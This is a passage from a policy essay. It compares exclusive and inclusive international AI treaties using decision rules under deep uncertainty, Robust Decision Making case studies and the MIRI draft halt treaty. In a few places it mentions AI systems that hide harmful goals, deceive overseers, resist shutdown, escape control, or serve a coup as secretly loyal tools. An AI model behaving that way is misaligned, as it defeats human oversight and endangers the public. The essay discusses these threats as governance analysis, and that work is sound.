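An exclusive AI regime fits Rawls's conditions badly. The probabilities are very uncertain, but a range from 0.12% to 20% is still information. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, as opposed to pure uncertainty, where nobody can say anything about the probability. People could hardly accept a catastrophe, but one could also happen under the exclusive regime, so the regime guarantees no minimum.

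Rawls's condition about gains is the hardest to meet. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk analysis, describes the field as promising "extraordinary benefits and unprecedented harms". States also differ in whether they care about the benefits they would give up. If the members of an exclusive regime apply the condition to themselves, they can meet it by shifting the loss to the excluded states, so the condition ought to apply to the states that would bear the loss.

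In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off, but he finds it attractive in four situations. In the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely, or unlikely but so terrible that it is still worth avoiding, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same precautions. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities. The difficulty in these last two situations is that avoiding the worst case may be very expensive or may mean giving up very large gains.

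Sunstein's later article considers several objections to maximin. One is that Gardiner's version is trivial, because a precaution that sacrifices almost nothing needs no special rule to justify it. Another is that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes known probabilities, but concedes that a version of it works when uncertainty is bounded. If everyone knew that the chance of a terrible outcome lay between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin over outcomes could still demand eliminating it, whatever the sacrifice. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would not demand this. In the AI example, it would favor having no agreement if the risk could be no higher than 0.05%.

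A society that used maximin against every hazard would also run out of money. Sunstein imagines one that spends everything on the first few of many possible catastrophes, whose probabilities are unknown, and has nothing left for serious dangers with a 90% chance of happening. He therefore suggests comparing how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives with how much a government loses by avoiding it, which doesn't require probabilities. In the example, choosing the exclusive regime over the inclusive one saves 45 units at the top of the range and loses 14.64 at the bottom, so planning for the worst looks reasonable. If the exclusive regime costs 50 units, choosing it saves 15 and loses 44.64, and planning for the worst looks unreasonable. For two options this comparison is the same as minimax regret, which suggests that people who find maximin attractive only when it sacrifices little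 are already using the regret rule.

### What the parties would argue about instead

Each rule replaces the argument about p with an argument about another quantity. The table shows which values of that quantity lead to which verdict, assuming the exclusive regime costs 20 units and the bottom of the range stays at 0.12%.

| Rule | What the parties must choose | No agreement | Inclusive regime | Exclusive regime |
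|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Top of the range | Below 1.7% | 1.7% to 5% | Above 5% |
| Minimax regret | Top of the range | Below 3.2% | 3.2% to 11.4% | Above 11.4% |
| Hurwicz's rule | Weight on the worst case | Below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.25 | Above 0.25 |
| Robust satisficing | Tolerable loss | Below 17 | 17 to 40 | 40 to 145 |

How much weight to give the worst case and how much loss to tolerate are value judgments. Governments routinely make such judgments and don't have to defend them as forecasts, which helps when forecasters can't agree. But Kenya and the United States could reasonably choose different values, and a treaty needs one value for each judgment.

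Where the top of the range lies is a hard factual question. If it is 10%, the median expert's estimate for rapid AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, maxmin expected utility favors the exclusive regime and minimax regret favors the inclusive one. Someone else could insist on 50%, or dismiss 20% as absurd. Philosophers who defend precaution usually require a worst case to be plausible before it counts. Hopster lists several names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes. The requirement excludes pure fantasy but helps little with an estimate that thoughtful people hold after eight weeks of argument.

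Dominitz and Manski had advised decision makers to consider a realistic set of possibilities, but later admitted that this only moved the vagueness to the word "realistic". In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), they propose letting each possibility belong to the set to a degree between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so one can change while the others stay the same. A decision maker can then multiply each regret by its case's degree of membership. If the cases are the skeptics' 0.12%, with full membership, and the worried group's 20%, the exclusive regime is best when the 20% has a degree of membership above about 0.43, and the inclusive regime is best when that degree is between about 0.05 and 0.43.

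They find that weighting in this way works well with minimax regret but often badly with maximin. One reason is that if welfare is a positive number, multiplying it by zero makes an impossible case look like the worst one. The weighted regret rule avoids that problem, and it lets the parties compromise over a disputed estimate instead of simply including or excluding it. But the skeptics would presumably argue for a degree of 0.4 and the worried for 0.5, with no more evidence for these figures than they had for their probabilities.

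The parties would have to agree on a rule, and on its weight or tolerance, before anyone calculated the losses under each regime. Otherwise each party could choose whichever rule, weight or tolerance produced the verdict it wanted. For example, a tolerable loss of 39 units leads to the inclusive regime and one of 41 to the exclusive regime, and no government could explain why its limit is 41 rather than 39 except by pointing to the result.

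## Testing AI regimes across many possible futures

Maximin, minimax regret and competing decision rules can be used when the probability of catastrophe is disputed, but in the example they still require fixed figures for how much of the risk each regime removes, 60% for the exclusive regime and 30% for the inclusive one. Those figures are unknown too. Robust Decision Making (RDM), the RAND method that often relies on robust satisficing, varies all the disputed numbers at once. Its users spend most of their effort finding out when each option fails and then improving it.

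Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backward. An ordinary analysis starts with a prediction and looks for the plan that suits it best. If the parties dispute the prediction, they argue about that instead of the plan, and if they all trust a wrong prediction, the plan fails. Users of RDM start with a plan and look for the futures that would break it:

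1. The parties list the uncertainties they can't control, the policies they could choose, a model of how these lead to outcomes, and the measures by which they will judge the outcomes.
2. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate a policy's failures from its successes. They call this scenario discovery.
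4. The parties redesign the policy to deal with those conditions, weigh what the changes would cost, and run the analysis again.

When there are two uncertainties, scenario discovery amounts to plotting each future as a dot on a chart and drawing a box around the area where most of the bad ones lie. The box can be rough and may contain some good outcomes, according to *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an introduction for policy researchers.

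### A water plan and a river

RAND used the method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND tested the plan in 200 futures with different climates, different prices for imported water and different degrees of success in meeting the agency's targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

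RAND varied six uncertainties, and the plan's failures came from a combination of three. Rain and snow had to decrease by at least 10%, the share that soaked into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imports more than expected. If any of the three didn't happen, the plan did reasonably well.

The analysts then compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive plans. Under an adaptive plan, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. Adding these checks to the 2005 plan, without changing the agency's first steps, cut the failures from 120 to about 30. Investing more in every area at the start would have prevented almost all the failures but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with some early investment in recycling and in storing water for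 dry years. This plan failed in 25 futures, which does not mean it had a 12.5% chance of failure, because the method does not assume that the futures are equally likely.

Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win agreement from its customers, including some who doubted climate change, but they are describing their own work. A larger application had a different result. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) tests six options for the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people, in 400 possible futures. The bureau, a federal agency, took this approach because research since 2004 had barely improved forecasts of the river's flow and earlier projections based on probabilities had not conveyed the real danger. It also published an online tool for designing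 and testing strategies. After four years of talks, the seven states that share the river still had not reached a long-term agreement.

The analysis clarified the trade-off between delivering water and keeping it in the reservoirs, but the states still had to decide who would give up how much. The federal government could propose its own plan because it operates the dams, but no one has similar authority over states that disagree about AI.

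### Two numbers in dispute

RDM can also show that people are arguing about the wrong number. In 2007 the US Congress debated whether to renew a program that backed private insurance against terrorism. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the program would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions in thousands of combinations and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners after an attack. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing. RAND found that the program would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

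The verdict on an exclusive AI regime similarly depends on how governments behave as well as on the danger. Let r be the share of the risk that the exclusive regime removes, so far fixed at 60%. Its loss is 1000p(1 − r) + 20, compared with 700p + 5 for the inclusive regime. The exclusive regime is therefore better only if

p × (r − 0.3) > 0.015

| Share of the risk the exclusive regime removes (r) | Exclusive regime is best if p is above |
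|---|---|
| 30% or less | Never |
| 35% | 30% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 80% | 3% |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% should prefer the inclusive regime if they think the exclusive regime would remove only 35% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 4% should prefer the exclusive regime if they think it would remove 80%. A survey of risk estimates alone could not tell either of them which regime to prefer.

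Suppose a regime fails if it does more than 10 units worse than the best option. The exclusive regime fails if p is below 1%, whatever r is, or if r is 30% or less, whatever p is. The inclusive regime fails only if p and r are both high, for example if r is 60% and p is above 8.3%. The water plan likewise failed only when several things went wrong together. This argument for the inclusive regime doesn't depend on anybody's estimate of p, but it does depend on the assumed costs and on the inclusive regime removing 30% of the risk.

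The share of futures in which each regime is best depends on how the analyst spreads the futures. Suppose p varies from 0.12% to 20% and r from 0 to 80%. The exclusive regime is best in 36% of the futures if the values of p are evenly spaced in percentage points, but in only 13% if each value is the same multiple of the one before. Mogensen and Thorstad raised this problem about measuring ranges. The conditions for failure are the same either way.

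Hundreds of forecasters have estimated p, but r has had hardly any attention. The experts' answers in the Delphi study imply that pragmatic measures would cut four of the most severe risks by 39% to 58%. The exclusive regime would be best only when p was above about 17% if r were 39%, or above about 5% if r were 58%. But the study did not ask about a ban on some states.

The value of r depends partly on who would cause the catastrophe. An exclusive regime can stop the excluded states from building dangerous systems and make its members more careful with their own. Suppose that, without an agreement, the members' developers would account for 80% of the risk, which is plausible while the leading companies are American and Chinese. Even if every excluded state obeyed the ban, the ban alone would remove at most 20% of the risk, and the inclusive regime would be better at every p. To reach 60%,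 the members would also have to halve the risk from their own projects. If powerful AI became so cheap that the excluded states accounted for 80% of the risk, the ban alone could remove up to 80%.

So a defender of the regime who stresses the danger of AI spreading to more countries has to show that those countries would cause much of the risk. Otherwise the case for the regime depends mainly on how its members would treat their own laboratories, and the Kenyan minister could reasonably ask to inspect those laboratories.

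The inclusive regime's 30% is also a guess. Only the difference between the two regimes' percentages matters, and if the risk is 10%, that difference has to be more than 15 percentage points for the exclusive regime to be better. Forecasters could therefore disagree about how well treaties work in general and still agree on which regime is better.

The conditions for failure also suggest how to redesign the exclusive regime. Its members could guarantee the excluded states access to their AI systems. If this lowered the regime's cost from 20 units to 12, the break-even risk at an r of 40% would fall from 15% to 7%. If r were 30% or less, the guarantee would help only if it made the exclusive regime cheaper than the inclusive one. Otherwise, the members would have to remove more of the risk, for example by submitting to outside inspection.

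### Starting with one regime and changing it later

States can choose an adaptive regime, which starts with one set of rules and changes them in response to signals the parties agree on beforehand. For example, states could sign an inclusive treaty and agree to restrict the largest training runs to a few inspected sites if outside evaluators found a system that could resist being shut down. They could also agree on conditions for loosening the rules and on a date when the treaty would expire unless they renewed it.

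The Colorado River proposal works in a similar way. The Bureau of Reclamation would reissue its operating rules about every two years until 2036, within limits on releases and shortages that it sets in advance. Officials must consult about further action when forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet above sea level, which is 10 feet above the lowest level at which the dam can produce power.

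Nobody knows where the equivalent level is for AI, and clear evidence of danger might arrive only with the disaster itself. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, warns that signals may appear only when it is already time to act, because everyone involved has reasons for secrecy. Test results can also surprise people. OpenAI's o3 matched a team of virologists years earlier than most participants in the biology study had expected.

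The example can be used to calculate how late a treaty can switch regimes and still be worthwhile. Suppose the treaty starts as inclusive and becomes exclusive if a signal shows that the risk is 20% rather than 0.12%. Let f be the share of the total danger that has passed before the switch, and assume that costs build up at the same pace. If the risk is 20%, the treaty's loss is 100 + 45f, so its regret is 45f. If the risk is 0.12% and there is no false alarm, its regret is 4.64. An exclusive regime in force from the start has a maximum regret of 19.28. By minimax regret, the adaptive treaty is therefore better if the signal arrives before about 43% of the danger has passed.

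A government that uses maxmin expected utility would not wait even then, because in its worst case the adaptive treaty loses 100 + 45f and the exclusive regime loses 100. If most of the danger comes from the first system that escapes control, f could be close to 1, which would make the adaptive treaty no better than the inclusive one.

The members could start with the exclusive regime and loosen it if the danger turns out to be small. If they lift the ban halfway through, the largest regret is about 12, compared with 22.5 for a treaty that starts inclusive and tightens halfway through. On these numbers, starting strict looks much better.

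However, that result assumes that the members would lift a ban that benefits them, and that the excluded states would then recover what they had lost. Both are doubtful. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the same five states kept their special status. A country that has spent ten years without frontier AI companies may also have lost its engineers and customers. If the costs continue in full after the ban ends, the largest regret returns to 19.28 and loosening the ban no longer has any advantage.

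Planners sometimes draw policy choices like a subway map, with policies as lines and stations where one can switch between them. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* points out that some lines have no transfer to others, or end altogether. An exclusive regime may leave the states it bars with no way to switch later. An inclusive regime is also hard to reverse, because once twenty states have trained frontier systems, a later ban can't take away what they have learned. The choice of a starting regime should therefore depend on both how likely each mistake is and how hard it would be to reverse.

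An expiry date can reduce one of these difficulties. Without one, the excluded states have to argue for ending the ban, with less evidence and power than the members. If the ban instead lapses unless the excluded states vote to renew it, the members have to argue for keeping it.

The signals can also cause problems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is mainly about companies' safety policies, but much of its argument applies to states. False alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Experiments with climate games also suggest that players stop cooperating when they don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. Any signal in an AI treaty would therefore have to be something the parties can observe, such as a test result, rather than something as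 vague as "dangerous AI".

Companies already make commitments of this kind, promising particular safety measures if their models reach particular abilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published thresholds differ a lot between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm when a company has crossed one. It proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what they would spend on it. They could also put up money they would lose if they failed to act. A similar registry for states would show excluded states beforehand whether the members had made any plan for lifting the ban.

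A signal is also useless if nobody can respond to it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the capacity and resources to act early and scale up their response. Under an adaptive treaty, states would have to train inspectors and settle their legal powers during the mild phase. That preparation costs money even if the signal never comes, so the 5 units assumed for the inclusive regime are probably too few if it might have to tighten quickly.

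### What people have tried for AI

People have recommended these methods for AI for several years. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, which grew out of a 2022 talk, named AI governance as one of the most relevant uses. Four years later, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* reported no sign of anyone using computers to explore large numbers of AI futures this way, and proposed that someone set up a consultancy to do it.

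RAND has instead studied how people respond to AI crises. Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour exercises, each of which took policymakers, researchers and industry leaders through one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence. The aim was to find out which decisions and plans they would need. Such exercises can reveal reactions that modellers had not thought of, but nine scenarios are far too few to identify the conditions under which a regime fails.

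Mengesha and colleagues came closer to RDM, though they asked what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis. They wrote scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, choosing them to differ as much as possible, regardless of likelihood. They also listed 65 capabilities, each an action on a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. In each scenario, a rater judges whether each capability would help, whether the government could use it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do to others.

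The researchers then ranked the capabilities by several decision rules. Mobilizing institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most of them. The exception was a rule that counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis. Containing systems already in use ranked first under that rule, meeting it in 32% of the scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilizing institutions. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that, if the pattern holds, a government could start preparing before it has settled its attitude to risk.

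That would be a useful result, since the decision rules for choosing between regimes so easily give different answers. But the pilot covers only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The researchers did the rating themselves, rated each capability at most twice, and describe their ranking as tentative. They also acknowledge that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, because the choice of scenarios then acts as a set of weights. In an American planning exercise they cite, 12 of 15 scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

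The pilot's most relevant finding for an adaptive regime is that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities at once. The pilot does not compare exclusive and inclusive regimes, contains no causal model and sets no triggers for action.

### The missing model

The biggest obstacle to using RDM for AI regimes is the model in the first step. Hydrologists can check a river model against decades of rainfall and reservoir levels, but there have been no frontier AI treaties to check a model against. Roussel and colleagues' game is one of the few formal models available, but it includes only the two leading states, so it can't produce a future in which an excluded state builds a system in secret, no matter how many combinations a computer runs.

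Lempert and colleagues would reply that they use models to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, not to predict. A model can therefore be useful even if nobody can confirm its assumptions. The formula with p and r, for example, shows that a defender of the exclusive regime has to believe that r is well above 30%, whether or not anyone can measure r.

This reply works well for uncertain numbers but not for missing mechanisms. In the formula, the regime removes a fixed share of the risk. That leaves out the possibility, raised by Davidson, that states might keep building chips during a treaty and race faster after it collapses. An analyst who has thought of this possibility can represent it by letting r go below zero, which makes the exclusive regime worse than no agreement at every p. But varying the numbers won't reveal a mechanism nobody has thought of. The two agencies that studied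 terrorism insurance could have tried any number of attack probabilities without discovering that their result depended on Congress.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and developing solutions with the people affected. For an AI regime, Washington, Beijing and the excluded states could each supply a model of how the others would behave, and the parties could look for a regime that performs acceptably in every model. If they all adapted the same model instead, they would probably share its mistakes. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* raises this risk about think tanks.

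Some parts of these models could draw on evidence. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with how states hide forbidden projects, which would help estimate how many excluded states would obey a ban. There is no comparable record of how much more careful an AI company becomes when it no longer has to worry about rivals. If the members account for most of the risk, the companies' added caution matters more than the excluded states' compliance.

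## Arguments from the worst case, and the worst case of the regime itself

Many people who want strict limits on AI think governments can decide whether to adopt a regime without a model of how treaties work. They make a worst-case argument that the worst outcome without a regime, usually human extinction, would be intolerable, and that this is enough to justify the regime, however uncertain the outcome's probability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed plans built on this argument. It drafts a treaty that would stop every member state from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades.

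### The argument at full strength

The argument starts from a difference between two mistakes. If states halt AI unnecessarily, they lose years of progress, but they can leave the treaty and resume. If they build a superintelligence that kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but that method doesn't work if the first serious failure ends humanity.

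States can't count on a warning either. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. They expect the hardest parts of alignment (giving AI systems the goals people intend) to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A system with harmful goals might also hide them until it was strong enough to act. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Allen (2026) quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many of today's safety methods.

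Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability by about two-thirds. The draft treaty requires states to put any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, under monitoring. If that rate held, inspectors would have to monitor single chips within three years to get the same assurance. This is why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs. And once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it.

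The last part of the argument is that even a small chance of extinction outweighs large ordinary costs. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and they consider that unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In the running example, if an existential catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the exclusive regime is the best option whenever the risk is above 0.5%. Someone who rejected it only because the risk was low would have to be more than 99.5% sure that no such catastrophe would happen.

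### What the draft treaty gives up

Scher and colleagues admit that under their treaty the world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that the treaty could help an authoritarian government, because it concentrates AI chips in monitored facilities and requires states to keep track of researchers.

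They still prefer a halt because they think racing is more dangerous, even for freedom. If a private company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with very little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to build institutions that could prevent this.

Earlier in 2025, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. States could build the ability to stop AI development worldwide and then use it. The American government could race to superintelligence and try to control AI development everywhere else. Governments could leave companies mostly alone, as they largely did at the time. Or rival states could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rated how much of each major risk the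 four scenarios involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In Barnett and Scher's ratings, the halt does at least as well as every other scenario on all four risks. Anyone who accepts the ratings doesn't need a worst-case argument, because only the halt's costs and difficulty count against it. But the ratings are the two authors' judgments and seem to describe a halt that works. The ratings leave out the danger that states attempt a halt and it collapses.

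The last column is also less favorable to the halt than its later defense. A halt and light regulation both rate "medium" for the risk of a lasting bad regime, whereas Scher and colleagues write that the default path carries far greater authoritarian risk than their treaty. This may be because they expect light regulation to give way to something worse, since Barnett and Scher call it untenable. A three-level scale is also too coarse to show a moderate difference.

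### Equal limits, unequal control

The draft's limits apply to all members, including the United States and China. No member may allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Every member must also ban certain AI research and put its large chip clusters in facilities that inspectors can visit.

Control of the treaty is much less equal. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus, and either country can veto the technical staff's decisions. Any training run above 10²² operations, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in about a week, needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If a university in Nairobi wanted to train a medium-sized model, either inspector could refuse, but Kenya would have no say over a similar run in California or Shenzhen.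 Any treaty member can request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own laboratories.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no AI agreement can work without those two countries. The council could admit others later. States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. The draft has the limits of an inclusive regime, but it is governed like an exclusive one. The Kenyan minister could object to having no vote, but could not complain that the leading states had exempted themselves from the ban.

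This argument gives little support to an exclusive regime whose members continue to build more powerful AI. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built by a careful member of the regime is dangerous too. Barnett and Scher give the US national project the highest rating for loss-of-control risk, even though it would limit the spread of AI to others. A defender of an exclusive regime has to argue that its members could safely build what other states could not, and how bad extinction would be is not evidence for that.

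### The four steps

A worst-case argument for a regime needs four steps:

1. A catastrophe is possible.
2. It is likely enough without the regime.
3. The regime would prevent it.
4. Nothing milder would.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known argument of this kind, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They applied methods that engineers use to justify the safety of aircraft or power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares also published a draft treaty, whose first article is almost identical to that of the MIRI draft.

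On what Barrett and colleagues call a simplified reading, the book's central claim requires four others to be true: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that the resulting system would not have goals compatible with human survival, that it would overpower human control, and that the first such failure would be final, with no usable warning.

The conclusion needs all four claims to be true, but each claim can be fairly doubtful. If a skeptic gives each one a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6%, which is still above the 5% at which the exclusive regime becomes best in the example. At 80% each, the chance is 41%. Somebody also has to build the system, and a skeptic could give some of the claims far less than 50%. Still, the first two steps can hold despite a lot of doubt.

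Barrett and colleagues say that justifying a treaty takes two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. They find that the book argues these "far less fully". They also note that its framing leaves out measures that one country could take alone, catastrophes caused by weaker AI systems, and new training methods that might produce safer AI. The single-country measures and the new training methods could turn out to be milder solutions.

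Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could answer every serious objection to the argument. Superintelligence does not exist and has no close predecessor, so reviewers cannot check the conclusion against experience and can only judge the reasoning.

Scher and colleagues do address the later steps. On prevention, they believed their treaty would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They wanted a halt before AI could automate AI research. By November 2026, according to Allen, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The draft treaty mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models. A treaty signed now might therefore need controls on running AI, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid because such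 controls are more invasive.

Scher and colleagues object to several milder measures. They argue that licensing would fail because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either. They think defensive technology would fall short because some attacks, such as biological ones, may be much easier to carry out than to stop. They regard relying on AI systems to solve alignment as an irresponsible gamble. These are reasonable objections to treating any one measure as a complete solution, but together the measures could still remove much of the risk.

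A shorter pause is harder for them to dismiss. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and object that it might not be enough. But a government has to weigh the risk that the later decades of a halt would remove against the losses they would cause, and the draft estimates neither. Barnett and Scher also recommend a milder first step, which they call an "Off Switch". Governments would prepare the laws, inspections and technology needed to stop dangerous AI projects, without stopping them yet. States could agree to this without agreeing about the risk. They might still wait too long to use it, but they could act faster than if they had prepared nothing.

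### Precaution on both sides

Barrett and colleagues list what could go wrong with each choice about the treaty, and the only catastrophe on their list comes from refusing to sign. If states refuse and are wrong, humanity dies out. States that halt AI by mistake lose its benefits, and any country that signs may fall behind those that don't.

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), a well-known attack on this way of thinking, argues that a strong principle of precaution gives no guidance because every option carries risks, including taking precautions. A regulator who delays a drug to protect patients from side effects may let other patients die waiting for it. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

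A halt to AI could have the same kind of hidden victims. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An advocate of the halt can accept all this and reply that late cures are better than extinction. Sunstein's objection is harder to answer if the regime itself could lead to a catastrophe.

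The most obvious way a regime could bring about its own worst case is by concentrating power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems could replace those people, and whoever builds or controls the systems could make them loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. A group with sole access to the strongest systems would also have an advantage over everyone who tried to stop it in planning, hacking and propaganda.

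An exclusive regime leaves fewer groups able to attempt this, but also fewer able to resist it. If a faction took over a member's AI project, the excluded states would have no comparable systems. This danger is much smaller under the MIRI draft, which also bars members from building such systems.

The regime's members could also become authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected little change with no assumption about AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. The eight democracies that could change include the United States, so an agreement between the United States and China would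 start with one authoritarian member, and the United States might later become authoritarian too.

Those forecasts are not conditional on any treaty, so they don't measure what an exclusive regime would add. They suggest that democracies would be safer under a treaty that slowed AI down. A treaty that let its members continue at full speed would leave them exposed to the same pressures and give any government that turned authoritarian a protected lead.

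Enforcement is another danger. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence built outside the treaty would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, "and must be treated accordingly". Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. If the project belonged to a nuclear-armed state, trying to stop it could start a war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as "low", but they appear to assume that almost every state with a serious AI program joins.

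The regime could also break down. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might come to fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Since states would keep their chips, a state that abandoned the treaty could move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay a new race by a decade or more, but would also end the safe uses of AI that the draft treaty is meant to protect. The draft's ban on research reduces the danger somewhat, because states that resumed racing would have no stock of better algorithms to start from.

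### How much added risk changes the verdict

Nobody seems to have estimated the catastrophe risk that an exclusive regime would create. The example can at least show how large it would have to be. Suppose the regime still removes 60% of the risk that exists without an agreement, but adds some risk of its own, which is the same whatever p is:

| Risk the exclusive regime adds | Exclusive regime is best if p is above |
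|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 percentage point | 8.3% |
| 2 points | 11.7% |
| 3 points | 15% |
| 4.5 points | 20% |

When p is 20%, the top of the range used so far, the exclusive regime leads by 45 units. An added risk of 4.5 points from the regime itself removes that lead, and with any greater added risk, even maximin, in the form that uses expected losses, favors the inclusive regime. Minimax regret switches to the inclusive regime much earlier, at an added risk of about 1.3 points. A government could therefore accept the worried group's estimate, plan for the worst, and still reject the exclusive regime because of what that regime might do.

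An inclusive regime could add risks too, for instance if a world AI authority became oppressive. This comparison depends only on how much more risk one regime adds than the other.

A lasting dictatorship might kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity. If the parties judge it half as bad as a catastrophe, an exclusive regime would have to raise the probability of dictatorship by 9 points to reverse the verdict at the top of the range. If they judge it a tenth as bad, the increase would have to be 45 points, and the danger of dictatorship alone would almost certainly not decide the matter. Barnett and Scher, at least, could not dismiss that danger as minor, because they treat a stable global dictatorship as one of the catastrophes to avoid.

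Advocates sometimes respond that extinction is far worse than anything else, but this doesn't help an exclusive regime that might itself cause extinction. If the stakes are so high that the ordinary costs of 5 and 20 units hardly matter, the better regime is the one with the lower total risk of extinction. The inclusive regime leaves 70% of the original risk, while the exclusive one leaves 40% and adds its own. The exclusive regime is therefore better only if the risk it adds is less than 30% of the original, which is 3 percentage points if p is 10% and 0.3 if p is 1%.

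### Who gains from the alarm

Worst-case arguments are useful to people who want power or money, because vaguer dangers are harder to disprove. The Iraq war is the usual cautionary example. In 2002 President George W. Bush told graduating army cadets that a country that waited for threats to materialize fully would have waited too long. The same reasoning underlies the claim that evidence about AI may come too late.

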